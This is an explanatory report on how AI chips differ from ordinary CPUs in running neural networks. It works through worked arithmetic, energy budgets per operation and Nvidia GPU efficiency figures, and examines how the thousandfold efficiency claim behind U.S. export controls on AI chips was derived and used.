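# AI chips versus ordinary processors: how large the efficiency gap is and what it means for hardware policy

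## What are AI chips, and what are ordinary processors?

An AI chip is a computer chip designed to run neural networks quickly and with little energy, which makes it less suited to other kinds of work. Nvidia's data-centre graphics processors and Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) are the best-known examples. Ordinary processors, or central processing units (CPUs), run the operating system and nearly everything else on a laptop or server. They can also run neural networks, because any CPU can do the multiplication and addition involved.

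Since October 2022 the United States has controlled the export of advanced AI chips to China, under rules that it has tightened and loosened several times. Saif Khan and Alexander Mann, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), set out the reasoning behind such controls in *AI Chips: What They Are and Why They Matter* (2020). They argued that governments cannot effectively control general-purpose AI software, datasets and algorithms, so attention falls on the hardware. But the controls would fail if a buyer cut off from AI chips could do the same work on CPUs at a tolerable cost. Khan and Mann responded to this concern by arguing that AI chips are tens or even thousands of times more efficient than CPUs at this work. Judging their claim requires knowing what the work consists of and how each kind of chip does it.

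### The arithmetic of a neural network

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by a set of weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. The network learns the weights, which make up most of its parameters. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers.

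Take a layer with three inputs and two neurons, and send two tokens through it:

| | Neuron A (weights 2, 1, 3) | Neuron B (weights 1, 4, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Token 1 (inputs 1, 2, 3) | 2×1 + 1×2 + 3×3 = 13 | 1×1 + 4×2 + 2×3 = 15 |
| Token 2 (inputs 2, 3, 1) | 2×2 + 1×3 + 3×1 = 10 | 1×2 + 4×3 + 2×1 = 16 |

This is a matrix multiplication of a grid of token values by a grid of weights. Each of the four results takes three multiplications and three additions, counting the addition of the first product to a running total of zero, so the whole table takes 24 FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on non-integer numbers, though the example uses whole numbers to keep the sums short. In general, multiplying an N-by-P matrix by a P-by-M matrix takes 2 × N × P × M operations, according to *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online guide *How To Scale Your Model*.

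Three features of this calculation shape the design of AI chips. The four results don't depend on each other, so four circuits could compute them at the same time. The sequence of steps is the same whatever the numbers are. The chip needs to fetch the six weights only once to use them for both tokens. Larger matrices allow more of this reuse, because doubling the sides of two square matrices multiplies the arithmetic by eight but the data by only four.

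In the example, six weights and two tokens take 24 FLOP, which is 2 FLOP per weight per token, a multiplication and an addition. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) derived the same rule of thumb for the transformer, the design behind current language models, where one pass through the model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Running a finished model in this way is called inference.

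Training, the process that sets the parameters, takes about 6 operations per parameter per token. The forward pass takes 2, and the backward pass, which works out how a change in each weight would change the model's error, takes 4. The backward pass takes twice as many because it needs two matrix multiplications for every one of the same size in the forward pass. One gives the effect of the weights on the error, and the other gives the effect of the layer's inputs, which the backward pass needs for the earlier layers. The paper on OpenAI's GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), used this count, and *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for research on scaling, still bases its estimates on it.

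Meta's Llama 3 70B has 70 billion parameters, so inference takes about 140 billion FLOP per token. In *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), Patel and Singh estimate that training it on 15 trillion tokens took 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10²⁴, FLOP. A chip running continuously at 10¹⁵ operations per second (FLOP/s) would need 200 years to complete the training.

The rules leave out attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the others in the text. Attention takes more computation per token as the text gets longer, but for most purposes the omission is small. In the models that the GPT-3 paper analysed, attention typically took less than 10% of the total computation. According to How To Scale Your Model, attention dominates training only when the text is longer than about eight times the model's width (the length of the list of numbers that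 represents each token), or about 64,000 tokens for a width of 8,000. Mixture-of-experts models need a different correction, because they send each token through only some of their parameters. Mixtral 8×7B has 46.7 billion parameters but uses 12.9 billion per token, so inference takes about 26 billion FLOP per token, not 93 billion.

### Four kinds of chip

A chip has room for a limited number of transistors, the tiny switches that make up its circuits. The main types of chip differ in how their designers divide that room among arithmetic, on-chip memory, control logic and wiring.

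A CPU devotes a large share of the chip to caches, which store recently used data for quick access, and to flow control, the logic that determines which instruction comes next. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its CUDA programming platform explains that this design aims to run one sequence of instructions as fast as possible. A CPU handles a few tens of such sequences at once. This suits ordinary software, which is full of "if this, then that" decisions. The table above contains no such decisions, so much of that machinery is of little use there. AI data centres still need CPUs, but CSET's *A Growing Yard*, an analysis of export controls on CPUs, notes that a single CPU often coordinates four or more AI chips.

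A graphics processing unit (GPU) devotes more of its transistors to arithmetic than a CPU does. It runs thousands of sequences of instructions in parallel, each more slowly than a CPU would. GPUs began as fixed circuits for drawing 3D scenes, which requires repeating the same small calculation for every point of an image. Parts of them were fully programmable by 2003, and in 2006 Nvidia introduced CUDA, which let programmers use them for calculations unrelated to graphics. Later designs added matrix units, which multiply small blocks of numbers in one step. Nvidia calls its version a tensor core. The early tensor core described in *A Computational Model for Tensor Core Units* (2019) multiplies 4-by-4 matrices and performs 64 multiply-and-add operations in each clock cycle, compared with the 12 needed for the entire table above.

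An application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) goes further and omits most functions that its intended task does not need. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) includes the floor plan of Google's first TPU, in which data buffers took 37% of the chip, computation 30%, input and output 10%, and control 2%. Its matrix unit was a grid of 256 by 256 multiply-and-add circuits, or 65,536 in all. The chip was still programmable within its field. It had about a dozen instructions and ran neural networks for several Google products.

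A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose function is set after manufacture. It consists of small lookup tables that an engineer can configure, and later reconfigure, to act as any logic gate. This flexibility requires programmable connections, which occupy up to 90% of the chip's area, according to *FPSA* (2019). *Fast Algorithms for Spiking Neural Network Simulation with FPGAs* (2024) notes that the resulting circuits are also slower than permanent ones and need more components. However, engineers can build arithmetic circuits with exactly the number of bits that a given network needs, an advantage that *Model Compression and Hardware-Aware Acceleration for Deep Learning on FPGAs* (2026) emphasizes. Engineers mostly use FPGAs for inference, often in devices whose makers have already settled on a model.

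More specialized chips are less flexible. Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues (2025), in *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends*, estimated how long it takes to adapt each type of chip to new code: seconds for a CPU, seconds to minutes for a GPU, minutes for a TPU, hours for an FPGA and months for an ASIC. They list the TPU separately because they reserve "ASIC" for chips tied to one narrow application. They found few such chips in AI, since most buyers want to run many different models on the same hardware. Xu, Banerjee and Gupta (2025), in *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks*, also list TPUs separately from ASICs. Jouppi and colleagues, who designed the TPU, call it an ASIC, and that sense of the word is more useful in policy writing.

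### Precision, memory, links and manufacturing

A chip's speed at this work depends on its number of arithmetic circuits and also on precision, the number of bits that store each number. Eight bits can distinguish 256 values and four bits only 16, which is too few for accounting but enough for much of the work in a neural network. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, reports in *What you need to know about AI chips* that common formats in AI have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4. As a rough rule, halving the precision doubles the number of operations a chip can perform per second, if it has circuits for the smaller format. It also halves the memory a model takes up. The weights of Llama 3 70B fill 140 gigabytes at 16 bits and 35 gigabytes at 4.

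The chip has to read those gigabytes from memory. Memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can read from or write to its memory each second, matters more when a language model writes an answer than when it reads a prompt. When the model reads a prompt, it processes all the tokens together and reuses each weight many times, as in the table, so arithmetic is the limit. When it writes an answer, it produces one token at a time, and for a single user the chip reads each weight from memory for only one multiplication and one addition. Suppose a chip could read one terabyte per second and perform 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. For each new token of Llama 3 70B at 16 bits, it would spend 0.14 seconds reading weights and about 0.00014 seconds on arithmetic. Operators reduce the problem by serving many users in one batch, so that the chip uses each weight more times per read. But each user's conversation also needs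 its own stored data, which the chip must reread for every token. Patel and Singh conclude that memory, more than arithmetic, is the decisive constraint on hardware for language models.

Leading AI chips therefore come with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted right beside the processor. CPUs rarely have it. A CPU may perform worse than an AI chip on one task because it has too few arithmetic circuits, and on another because it has too little memory bandwidth. There is no reason to expect the two gaps to be the same size.

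The largest models do not fit in one chip's memory, and training them on a single chip would take 200 years. Developers therefore split the task across many chips, thousands of them for systems such as ChatGPT, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). The chips exchange data through links called the interconnect. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductors and Artificial Intelligence* identifies processing power and the speed of data transfer between chips as the two properties that typically help training.

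Finally, chips differ in their process node, the generation of manufacturing technology used to make them. Newer nodes fit more transistors into the same area. Nodes have names such as 7 nm or 3 nm, but these no longer correspond to the size of any part of the chip, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026). A newer node improves CPUs as well as AI chips, so comparing a new AI chip with an old CPU measures progress in manufacturing as well as the effect of specialization.

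### Three comparisons under one name

"Specialized versus commodity hardware" sounds like one contrast, but writers use it, or close variants of it, for three.

The argument for export controls rests on comparing AI chips with CPUs. In *Why AI Chips Matter*, the short companion to his report with Mann, Khan (2020) defines "ordinary chips" as general-purpose chips such as CPUs. Both publications count GPUs, FPGAs and AI-specific ASICs as AI chips. The boundary has since blurred, because CPU designers have started to add matrix units. Intel's fifth-generation Xeon processors have them, and Alibaba Cloud has advertised these CPUs as an alternative to dedicated AI chips for running models, though CSET knew of little use of CPUs for training them.

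Data-centre GPUs and gaming graphics cards both do parallel arithmetic well, but gaming cards are commodity hardware in the sense that shops sell them to consumers in large numbers. They also generally lack HBM and the fast links that connect data-centre GPUs. Khan and Mann's definition does not separate the two, so a gaming card counts as an "AI chip" in their comparison. Even an accurate figure for the gap between GPUs and CPUs would not show whether a warehouse of gaming cards could stand in for a data centre. This question is practical for regulators because Nvidia has produced a reduced version of a GeForce gaming card, the RTX 4090D, for sale in China.

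Engineers often compare ASICs with GPUs, and in that comparison the GPU counts as the general-purpose chip rather than as an AI chip. Patel and Singh, for example, contrast "general-purpose GPUs" with "domain-specific" chips such as the TPU. A reader who takes "general-purpose" to mean "CPU" will mistake a result about TPUs and GPUs for one about TPUs and CPUs.

"There really isn't a completely agreed upon definition of AI chips," Hanna Dohmen, a CSET analyst, told the Associated Press. CSET's 2020 definition excluded CPUs, but the one it later used to catalogue more than 900 products covers any processor, including a CPU, that accelerates the training or running of AI models. A Xeon with matrix units is therefore an ordinary processor under the 2020 definition but an AI chip under the later one.

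## Where does the thousandfold figure come from?

The thousandfold figure goes back to two CSET publications of April 2020, a report by Khan and Mann and a short policy brief by Khan. In the report, Khan and Mann put the advantage of AI chips over CPUs at "tens or even thousands of times", in speed as well as efficiency, and for inference as well as training. They use "efficiency" for the number of computations a chip completes per unit of energy. The same range therefore covers two properties, two tasks, and GPUs, FPGAs and ASICs, which differ widely from one another.

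Khan and Mann made a similar claim about cost, that the same AI application can be tens to thousands of times as expensive to run on general-purpose chips or older AI chips as on newer AI chips. Because the comparison includes older AI chips, the ratio reflects the age of the hardware as well as its design.

Neither the report's summary nor the brief gives a benchmark, a pair of chips or a number format for either end of the range. Both refer readers to the body of the report for the data, so the brief restates the same evidence rather than providing a second estimate.

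### Two factors multiplied together

In the brief, Khan expressed the gap as cost-effectiveness, the amount of calculation a buyer gets for the money spent on buying and running a chip. He split it into two factors. Over a typical three-year life, chips from state-of-the-art factories are at least 10 times as cost-effective as similar chips made with old technology. For training, chips designed for AI are 10 to 1,000 times as cost-effective as ordinary chips. Multiplying the two factors gives his combined figure of 100 to 10,000.

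If training a model costs 1 unit on a state-of-the-art AI chip, these factors imply the following costs on other hardware:

| Chip | Cost of the same training |
|---|---|
| State-of-the-art AI chip | 1 |
| Old AI chip | at least 10 |
| State-of-the-art CPU | 10 to 1,000 |
| Old CPU | 100 to 10,000 |

The figure of 10,000 applies only to a buyer who can only get old CPUs. If a rule restricts AI chips but not CPUs, the third row applies, so the relevant range for such a rule is 10 to 1,000.

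That is still a very wide range. Khan and Mann wrote that training a leading AI system could take a month and cost $100 million. If current CPUs multiplied that cost by 10, the same training would cost $1 billion, which a determined government could pay, so the controls would be a nuisance. If they multiplied it by 1,000, it would cost $100 billion, and the controls would come close to prohibiting it.

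The meaning of "state-of-the-art" has also shifted. In the brief, Khan used it for chips with transistors of 16 nm or smaller, covering the four most advanced generations and technology up to five years old. The most advanced chips then were at 5 nm, and by December 2026 even those would be more than five years old. The factor of 10 for manufacturing is therefore the gap between 2020's newer factories and the ones before them, and it doesn't apply to a comparison between, say, 3 nm and 7 nm chips.

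Scotten Jones criticized part of the manufacturing estimate within months. He runs a company that sells cost models to the semiconductor industry, so he has a commercial interest in the subject. *Leading Edge Foundry Wafer Prices* (Jones, 2020) examined CSET's estimates of what the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC charges for a wafer, the disc of silicon that a factory cuts into chips. CSET had used TSMC's accounts to calculate the shares of revenue that went to depreciation, other costs and profit, then applied the same shares to every process node.

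Jones objected that the shares differ from node to node. TSMC writes off its equipment over five years and its buildings over ten, so by 2020 its 90 nm production carried no depreciation, while its 5 nm production carried a great deal. He also pointed out that TSMC doesn't pass all the savings on old nodes to its customers. He judged CSET's prices too low at 90 nm and too high at 5 nm, though not wrong by an order of magnitude.

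These errors don't undermine Khan's argument. Correcting them would make old chips more expensive and new chips cheaper, increasing the advantage of new manufacturing. The errors also affect only the purchase price, and Khan and Mann attribute much of old chips' disadvantage to electricity, because larger transistors use more of it.

### Twenty-six years of Moore's Law

Khan and Mann wrote that an AI chip a thousand times as efficient as a CPU offers an improvement equivalent to 26 years of CPU progress driven by Moore's Law, the tendency of the number of transistors on a chip to double at regular intervals.

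A thousandfold gain is about ten doublings, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Over 26 years, that is one doubling every 2.6 years. But Khan and Mann describe Moore's Law as a doubling "roughly every two years", which would produce the same gain in about 20 years.

The most likely explanation is that the two rates measure different things. Moore's Law is about the number of transistors, and a CPU's speed and efficiency may not grow at the same rate. Khan and Mann also wrote that chips became millions of times faster and more efficient between the 1960s and the 2010s. A millionfold gain over 50 years is about 20 doublings, or one every 2.5 years, which is close to the rate behind their conversion. So 26 years is a reasonable estimate of how long CPUs once took to improve a thousandfold, though 20 years is better if we assume the usual pace of Moore's Law.

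The choice between the two rates matters less than the choice of where to stand in the range:

| Efficiency gain | Doublings | Years at one doubling per 2 years | Years at one doubling per 2.6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.3 | 7 | 9 |
| 100 times | 6.6 | 13 | 17 |
| 1,000 times | 10 | 20 | 26 |

Khan and Mann converted only the thousandfold figure, the top of their range, into years of progress. They worded the comparison as a conditional, but it is the only vivid one in their summary. The bottom of the range would be equivalent to less than a decade of progress.

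The ratio of costs is a better guide for policy than the 26 years, because a buyer without AI chips can buy more CPUs and pay for the electricity instead of waiting. CPUs would not catch up with AI chips after 26 more years of progress, since AI chips gain from smaller transistors too. Khan and Mann also argued that Moore's Law was slowing, so no one can count on ten more doublings at the old pace.

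### A thousand times better than what?

A factor of 1,000 is much more plausible for some pairs of chips than for others. It is at least conceivable between a CPU and a GPU, because a GPU does much more in parallel, and matrix units and lower precision can add a lot to that advantage.

Figures from the period suggest that a thousandfold gap between GPUs and more specialized chips is implausible. Hwang (2018), in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, reported that Google's TPU ran inference 15 to 30 times faster than contemporary GPUs and CPUs. He also cited a claim by Graphcore, a start-up, that eight of its cards matched 128 GPUs, or 16 GPUs per card. These figures are far below 1,000, even though companies tend to present their own products favourably. Khan and Mann's range uses CPUs as its baseline, so a reader who applies it to the step from GPUs to TPUs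 will expect far too much from specialization.

The task matters as much as the baseline. NVIDIA published a comparison of two of its GPUs with a pair of high-end Intel CPUs from the same period. The task was inference on ResNet-50, a widely used image-recognition network:

| | Two Intel Xeon 9282 CPUs | One Nvidia V100 | One Nvidia T4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images per second | 7,878 | 7,844 | 4,944 |
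| Rated power | 800 W | 350 W | 70 W |
| Images per second per watt | 10 | 22 | 71 |

The V100 did the work of two CPUs and was a little over twice as energy-efficient. The T4, a smaller chip, was about seven times as efficient as the CPUs. Both results fall below the "tens" at the bottom of Khan and Mann's range, even though they come from a company with a strong incentive to make CPUs look bad.

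The comparison covers only one network and uses the chips' rated power instead of their measured consumption. It also excludes training, which is what Nvidia designed the V100 for and what Khan's range of 10 to 1,000 refers to. Still, it shows that "tens" was not a minimum for all AI work in 2020. The table also shows that a slower chip can be more efficient, since the T4 was slower than the V100 but did three times as much work per watt.

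All of these ratios compare chips running much the same calculation. An algorithm that skipped most of the multiplications could change the result in the CPU's favour.

### From an estimate to a premise of policy

The report was widely read. Jones wrote his critique because he had seen several articles on wafer prices that all quoted CSET's estimates. The Associated Press referred to the report in its June 2024 article *How Nvidia became an AI giant*. The report is also the first item in the main part of a reading list by Lennart Heim, who researches compute governance, the use of computing power to regulate AI.

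Heim, in *Transformative AI and Compute*, summarizes the report as finding that AI chips outperform CPUs "in speed by ten to a thousand times" and are "thus much more energy efficient". This roughly keeps both ends of the range but merges separate findings about speed and efficiency. A faster chip is not necessarily more efficient, because it may draw more power. The summary also omits which chips and tasks belong to each end of the range, so a reader can't tell whether 10 or 1,000 is closer to the truth in a given case, and the larger number comes with a memorable comparison.

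CSET's policy argument did not originally depend on the larger number. In *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States and its Allies*, published in December 2019, Khan focused on photolithography equipment, the machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon. CSET had identified these machines as a key constraint on China's ability to make chips at 45 nm and below. Only companies in the Netherlands and Japan sold them, and some of the related research took place in the United States. Khan argued that coordinated controls by the three countries could keep China dependent on imported American and allied chips for high-end AI. The aim at that point was for China to keep buying these chips rather than become able to make them.

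In the April 2020 brief, Khan calculated that the few factories able to make state-of-the-art AI chips accounted for 8.5% of the world's chip-making capacity. He thought the United States and its allies could work together to prevent China from producing such chips for at least a decade.

The case for controls on manufacturing equipment can rest on the manufacturing factor of at least 10. It doesn't require a large gap between AI chips and CPUs, because advanced CPUs need advanced factories too, and a country without the equipment would struggle to make either. The case for controlling finished AI chips but not CPUs depends on the specialization factor, which ranges from 10 to 1,000.

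Khan and Mann also supplied the premise for this second kind of control. They wrote that training on CPUs, or even on older AI chips, would cost orders of magnitude more and make it "virtually impossible" to stay at the frontier of research and deployment. This follows easily at the upper end of the range, but whether it holds at the lower end depends on the developer's budget.

Later work on compute governance adopted the premise without the thousandfold figure. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that computing power is a good target for regulation because governments can detect it, deny access to it and measure it, and because a few companies dominate key steps in the supply of AI chips. They cite Khan and Mann for the statement that AI chips bring "significant efficiency and performance boosts". One safeguard they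 recommend is excluding small-scale AI computing and all non-AI computing from governance.

Sastry and colleagues propose this exclusion to limit the harm that regulation could do, for example to privacy. This is a sensible aim, since few people would want a government to track every laptop. But the exclusion is safe only if unregulated hardware cannot do the work of regulated hardware, and for CPUs the evidence for that is the efficiency gap. As another safeguard, they propose periodically reviewing which computing technologies to control, which would let regulators respond if the gap turned out to be smaller than assumed.

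Sastry and colleagues also define "AI chips" more narrowly, as high-end, data-centre-grade chips, which leaves out the gaming cards that Khan and Mann include. The 2020 range compares AI chips with CPUs, so it doesn't support exempting those cards. Whether CPUs themselves fall outside the category has also become less clear, because CSET later found that American export controls on advanced chips covered some CPUs.

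## Why do AI chips need less energy for the same calculation?

A CPU spends most of its energy handling instructions and moving data, and little on arithmetic. AI chips spread that overhead across many calculations at once. Using less energy per operation lowers electricity bills and also lets a chip do more operations per second, because heat limits how much power it can draw. Power is the energy per operation multiplied by the number of operations per second, so a chip that uses 1 picojoule (pJ, a trillionth of a joule) per operation draws 1,000 watts at 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 100 pJ per operation, it would draw 100,000 watts and the heat would destroy it.

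### One multiplication and addition on a CPU

In the two-neuron example from the start of this report, neuron A first multiplies its weight of 2 by an input of 1 and adds the product to a running total. A simple CPU needs about four instructions for this: two to load the numbers, one to multiply and one to add. For each instruction, the CPU fetches it from a cache, decodes it to work out which circuits to use, reads the numbers from small stores called registers, carries out the operation and writes the result back.

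Hameed, Qadeer and colleagues (2011), in *Understanding Sources of Inefficiency in General-Purpose Chips*, analysed where the energy goes in a chip with four simple processors. Each instruction took about 140 pJ. They found that removing instruction fetching and decoding would improve efficiency by less than a third, and that removing everything except the arithmetic circuits would improve it twentyfold. These findings imply roughly the following budget:

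| Part of the processor | Energy per instruction |
|---|---|
| Fetching and decoding the instruction | less than 35 pJ |
| Data cache, registers, pipeline and control | about 100 pJ |
| Arithmetic circuits | about 7 pJ |

Faster CPUs have more overhead because they run instructions out of order to avoid waiting, and they need extra circuits to keep track of them. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) gives 250 pJ for one instruction on one such CPU, the ARM A-15. A 16-bit integer addition on the same 28 nm process takes 0.032 pJ, so overhead accounts for 99.99% of the instruction's energy. Dally is Nvidia's chief scientist and chose an extreme example, since few operations take as little energy as an integer addition.

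The standard source for the cost of other operations is a table that the engineer Mark Horowitz presented in 2014, which Dally reprints. It applies to 45 nm chips:

| Operation | Energy |
|---|---|
| 8-bit integer addition | 0.03 pJ |
| 8-bit integer multiplication | 0.2 pJ |
| 16-bit floating-point addition | 0.4 pJ |
| 16-bit floating-point multiplication | 1.1 pJ |
| 32-bit floating-point addition | 0.9 pJ |
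| 32-bit floating-point multiplication | 3.7 pJ |
| Reading 32 bits from a small on-chip memory | 5 pJ |
| Reading 32 bits from main memory | 640 pJ |

A multiplication and an addition in 16-bit floating-point, a format that can store non-integer numbers, together take 1.5 pJ, less than 1% of the 250 pJ used by the whole instruction. Reading one number from main memory takes more than 400 times as much energy as this arithmetic.

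Newer manufacturing has made the imbalance worse because it has cut the energy used for arithmetic more than the energy used for on-chip memory. A 32-bit floating-point operation takes 1.31 pJ at 7 nm, down from 3.7 pJ at 45 nm, according to *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026), which takes its figures from a Google paper on a later TPU. Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, reports in its summary of the same Google paper that the average gain from 45 nm to 7 nm was 2.6 times, but only 1.3 to 2.4 times for on-chip memory.

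### Many calculations per instruction

The most direct remedy is to get more arithmetic out of each instruction. Dally estimates that a GPU spends about 30 pJ on fetching and decoding an instruction and fetching its data, again at 45 nm. The cost is the same for a small instruction and a large one:

| GPU instruction | Arithmetic | Overhead | Overhead as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 16-bit multiplication and addition | 1.5 pJ | 30 pJ | 95% |
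| Four of them | 6 pJ | 30 pJ | 83% |
| 16-bit matrix instruction | 110 pJ | 30 pJ | 21% |
| 8-bit matrix instruction | 160 pJ | 30 pJ | 16% |

Nvidia's first tensor core did 64 multiply-and-add operations at a time. If the 16-bit matrix instruction does the same, which is consistent with the 110 pJ it uses for arithmetic, each operation takes about 2.2 pJ in total. An operation done on its own would take 31.5 pJ, about 14 times as much.

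The saving is more than a hundredfold compared with the 250 pJ CPU instruction. But most CPUs also have vector instructions, which apply one operation to several numbers. If a vector instruction did 16 multiplications and additions for the same 250 pJ, each would use about 16 pJ and the gap would shrink to about sevenfold. The true gap is somewhat larger, because a vector instruction uses more energy than a simple one and the CPU figure comes from a newer manufacturing process. A comparison with "a CPU" can therefore produce a factor of 100 or a factor of 10, depending on how well the software uses the CPU.

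### Lower precision

Using fewer bits per number also saves energy. In Horowitz's table, a multiplication and an addition together take 4.6 pJ in 32-bit floating point and 0.23 pJ with 8-bit integers, a twentyfold difference. Jouppi and colleagues report that an 8-bit integer multiplier also takes up a sixth of the area of a 16-bit floating-point one, so a designer can fit more of them on a chip.

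AI chips benefit from this more than CPUs do. On the 250 pJ CPU, cutting the arithmetic from 4.6 pJ to 0.23 pJ saves less than 2% of the energy, because the overhead stays the same. A CPU gains mainly by packing more small numbers into each vector instruction. On a matrix unit, arithmetic uses most of the energy, so the same reduction saves most of the total.

### The systolic array

A chip can still waste energy if it returns to memory for every number. Google's TPU avoids this with a systolic array, a grid of multiply-and-add circuits that pass numbers directly to their neighbours.

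For the two-neuron example, the grid would have three rows, one for each input, and two columns, one for each neuron. The chip first loads a weight into each cell: 2, 1 and 3 down neuron A's column, and 1, 4 and 2 down neuron B's. Inputs then enter from the left and move one cell to the right with each clock tick, while running totals move one cell down. Each cell multiplies the passing input by its weight and adds the total from the cell above. Each row starts one tick after the row above it, so the input and the total arrive together.

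Token 1, with inputs 1, 2 and 3, moves through the grid like this:

| Tick | Neuron A's column | Neuron B's column |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2×1 = 2 | |
| 2 | 2 + 1×2 = 4 | 1×1 = 1 |
| 3 | 4 + 3×3 = 13 | 1 + 4×2 = 9 |
| 4 | | 9 + 2×3 = 15 |

Token 2 follows one tick behind, and its results, 10 and 16, come out at ticks 4 and 5.

If the chip handled the 12 multiplications and additions separately, it would read a weight, an input and a running total for each, up to 36 numbers in all, and write 12 results. The array reads only the six weights and six inputs, and writes four results.

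Larger arrays save more energy because they use each input more times. In the first TPU's 256-by-256 array, each input passes through 256 cells after a single read, while each number in the early tensor core's 4-by-4 matrices is used only four times. According to Dally, reading a 32-bit word from a large on-chip memory takes 50 pJ, 250 times as much as an 8-bit multiplication. Spread over 256 uses, the read takes about as much energy per use as the multiplication. In a talk on the TPU, Jouppi (2025), in *Architectures for the AI Era*, said that such an array reuses data more than 100 times and cuts the overhead per calculation more than tenfold.

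The array is efficient only when it is full. At tick 1 of the example, only one of the six cells is working. A large array also wastes much of its capacity on small matrices.

### Memory and control

The energy needed also depends on how far data travels. In Dally's figures, reading a word takes 5 pJ from a memory of a few kilobytes next to the arithmetic circuits, 50 pJ from a memory of several megabytes elsewhere on the chip, and 640 pJ from the separate chips that make up main memory. If a result stays on the chip between two layers of a network, reading it therefore takes over 90% less energy than reading it from main memory.

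AI chips manage their on-chip memory differently from CPUs, but they don't necessarily have more of it. The first TPU had 28 megabytes, while the Intel CPU that Google compared it with had 51. A CPU's hardware guesses which data the program will need next and keeps that data in its caches. On the TPU, software plans the use of the memory in advance, which works because the steps of the calculation are known.

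Large models don't fit in a chip's own memory, so the chip has to read their weights from separate memory. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* gives 250 to 450 picojoules for reading 64 bits from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), compared with 1,300 picojoules from the DDR memory that CPUs normally use. HBM therefore uses about a third to a fifth as much energy per read.

Reducing control circuitry saves little energy by itself, as the "less than a third" figure from Hameed and colleagues shows. It helps more when combined with long-running instructions. A single 12-byte matrix instruction on the TPU can keep the array busy for thousands of clock cycles, so handling the instruction adds almost no energy per calculation. Savings overlap like this throughout the chip, so multiplying them together would overstate the total.

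### Specializing a processor in stages

Hameed and colleagues measured how the savings add up by converting a general-purpose processor into a specialized one. Their study, first published in 2010, used video compression, for which commercial ASICs already existed as a benchmark.

| Version of the processor | Energy compared with an ASIC | Share of energy spent on arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 500 times | about 5% |
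| With vector and combined instructions | 50 times | about 10% |
| With custom units | 3 times | 35–40% in the main steps |

In the first stage, the researchers added vector instructions that did up to 18 operations at once. They also let the processor issue two or three instructions together and merged common sequences of instructions into single ones. These changes made the processor ten times as efficient. In the second stage, they built units for particular steps of the task. One unit compared 256 pairs of pixels per cycle and kept the image in registers that could shift it in any direction, so the processor didn't have to reload it. The resulting design was 160 times as efficient as the original.

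The final version was still programmable, but it came within a factor of three of the ASIC. This suggests that the large gap is between chips with and without units suited to the calculation, and that adding such units to a CPU can close much of it.

Video compression is a favourable case for specialised chips because its basic operations, on 8- to 16-bit integers, use very little energy. Hameed and colleagues noted that floating-point operations use about ten times as much energy, so a processor that does ten of them at once is already close to the best possible efficiency. They predicted that gains of 100 to 1,000 times over CPUs would require programmers to rewrite their algorithms around simple, low-energy operations. AI developers have since done much of this by moving to smaller number formats.

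### A decade of Nvidia GPUs

Nvidia's own figures show the same pattern. Dally broke down the growth in peak inference speed from the K20X GPU of 2012 to the H100, and Dally (2024), in *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, extended the breakdown to the B200:

| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller number formats | 16 times | 32 times |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 times | 12.5 times |
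| Process node | 2.5 times | 3 times |
| Sparsity | 2 times | 2 times |
| Chip size | | 2 times |
| Product | 1,000 times | 4,800 times |

Dally rounds the second total to 5,000 and puts the gain in energy efficiency at 1,250 times, which implies that power consumption quadrupled.

These are peak speeds, and a user may not get all of the gains. Sparsity means skipping multiplications by zero, and Nvidia's version works only if at least two of every four neighbouring values are zero. Smaller number formats help only models that tolerate them. Without these two factors, the thousandfold gain falls to about 31-fold. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that mixing formats nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress, and that formats cannot keep shrinking.

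Dally compares GPUs with older GPUs, so his thousandfold gain doesn't show a thousandfold gap between GPUs and CPUs. His figures do indicate that manufacturing contributed little to the gain, since going from 28 nm to 4 nm accounted for a factor of three. That is well below the factor of at least 10 in Khan's brief, although Khan compared total costs across earlier generations.

### Work that does not speed up

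A matrix unit speeds up only matrix multiplication, so the rest of the work limits the overall gain. By Amdahl's law, if work that takes a share *p* of the running time becomes *s* times faster, the whole task becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. Suppose matrix multiplication takes 90% of the time on a CPU and an AI chip does it 1,000 times faster. The new running time is 0.1 + 0.9/1,000, or about 0.101 of the old one, so the whole task is only 9.9 times faster.

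| Share of time spent on matrix multiplication | Overall speed-up if that part becomes 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|
| 90% | 9.9 times |
| 99% | 91 times |
| 99.9% | 500 times |

The same formula applies to energy. In the video encoder, one step with many if-then decisions initially used only 1.7% of the energy. If Hameed and colleagues had not improved that step, they could not have cut total energy use by more than a factor of 59, however efficient they made the rest of the encoder.

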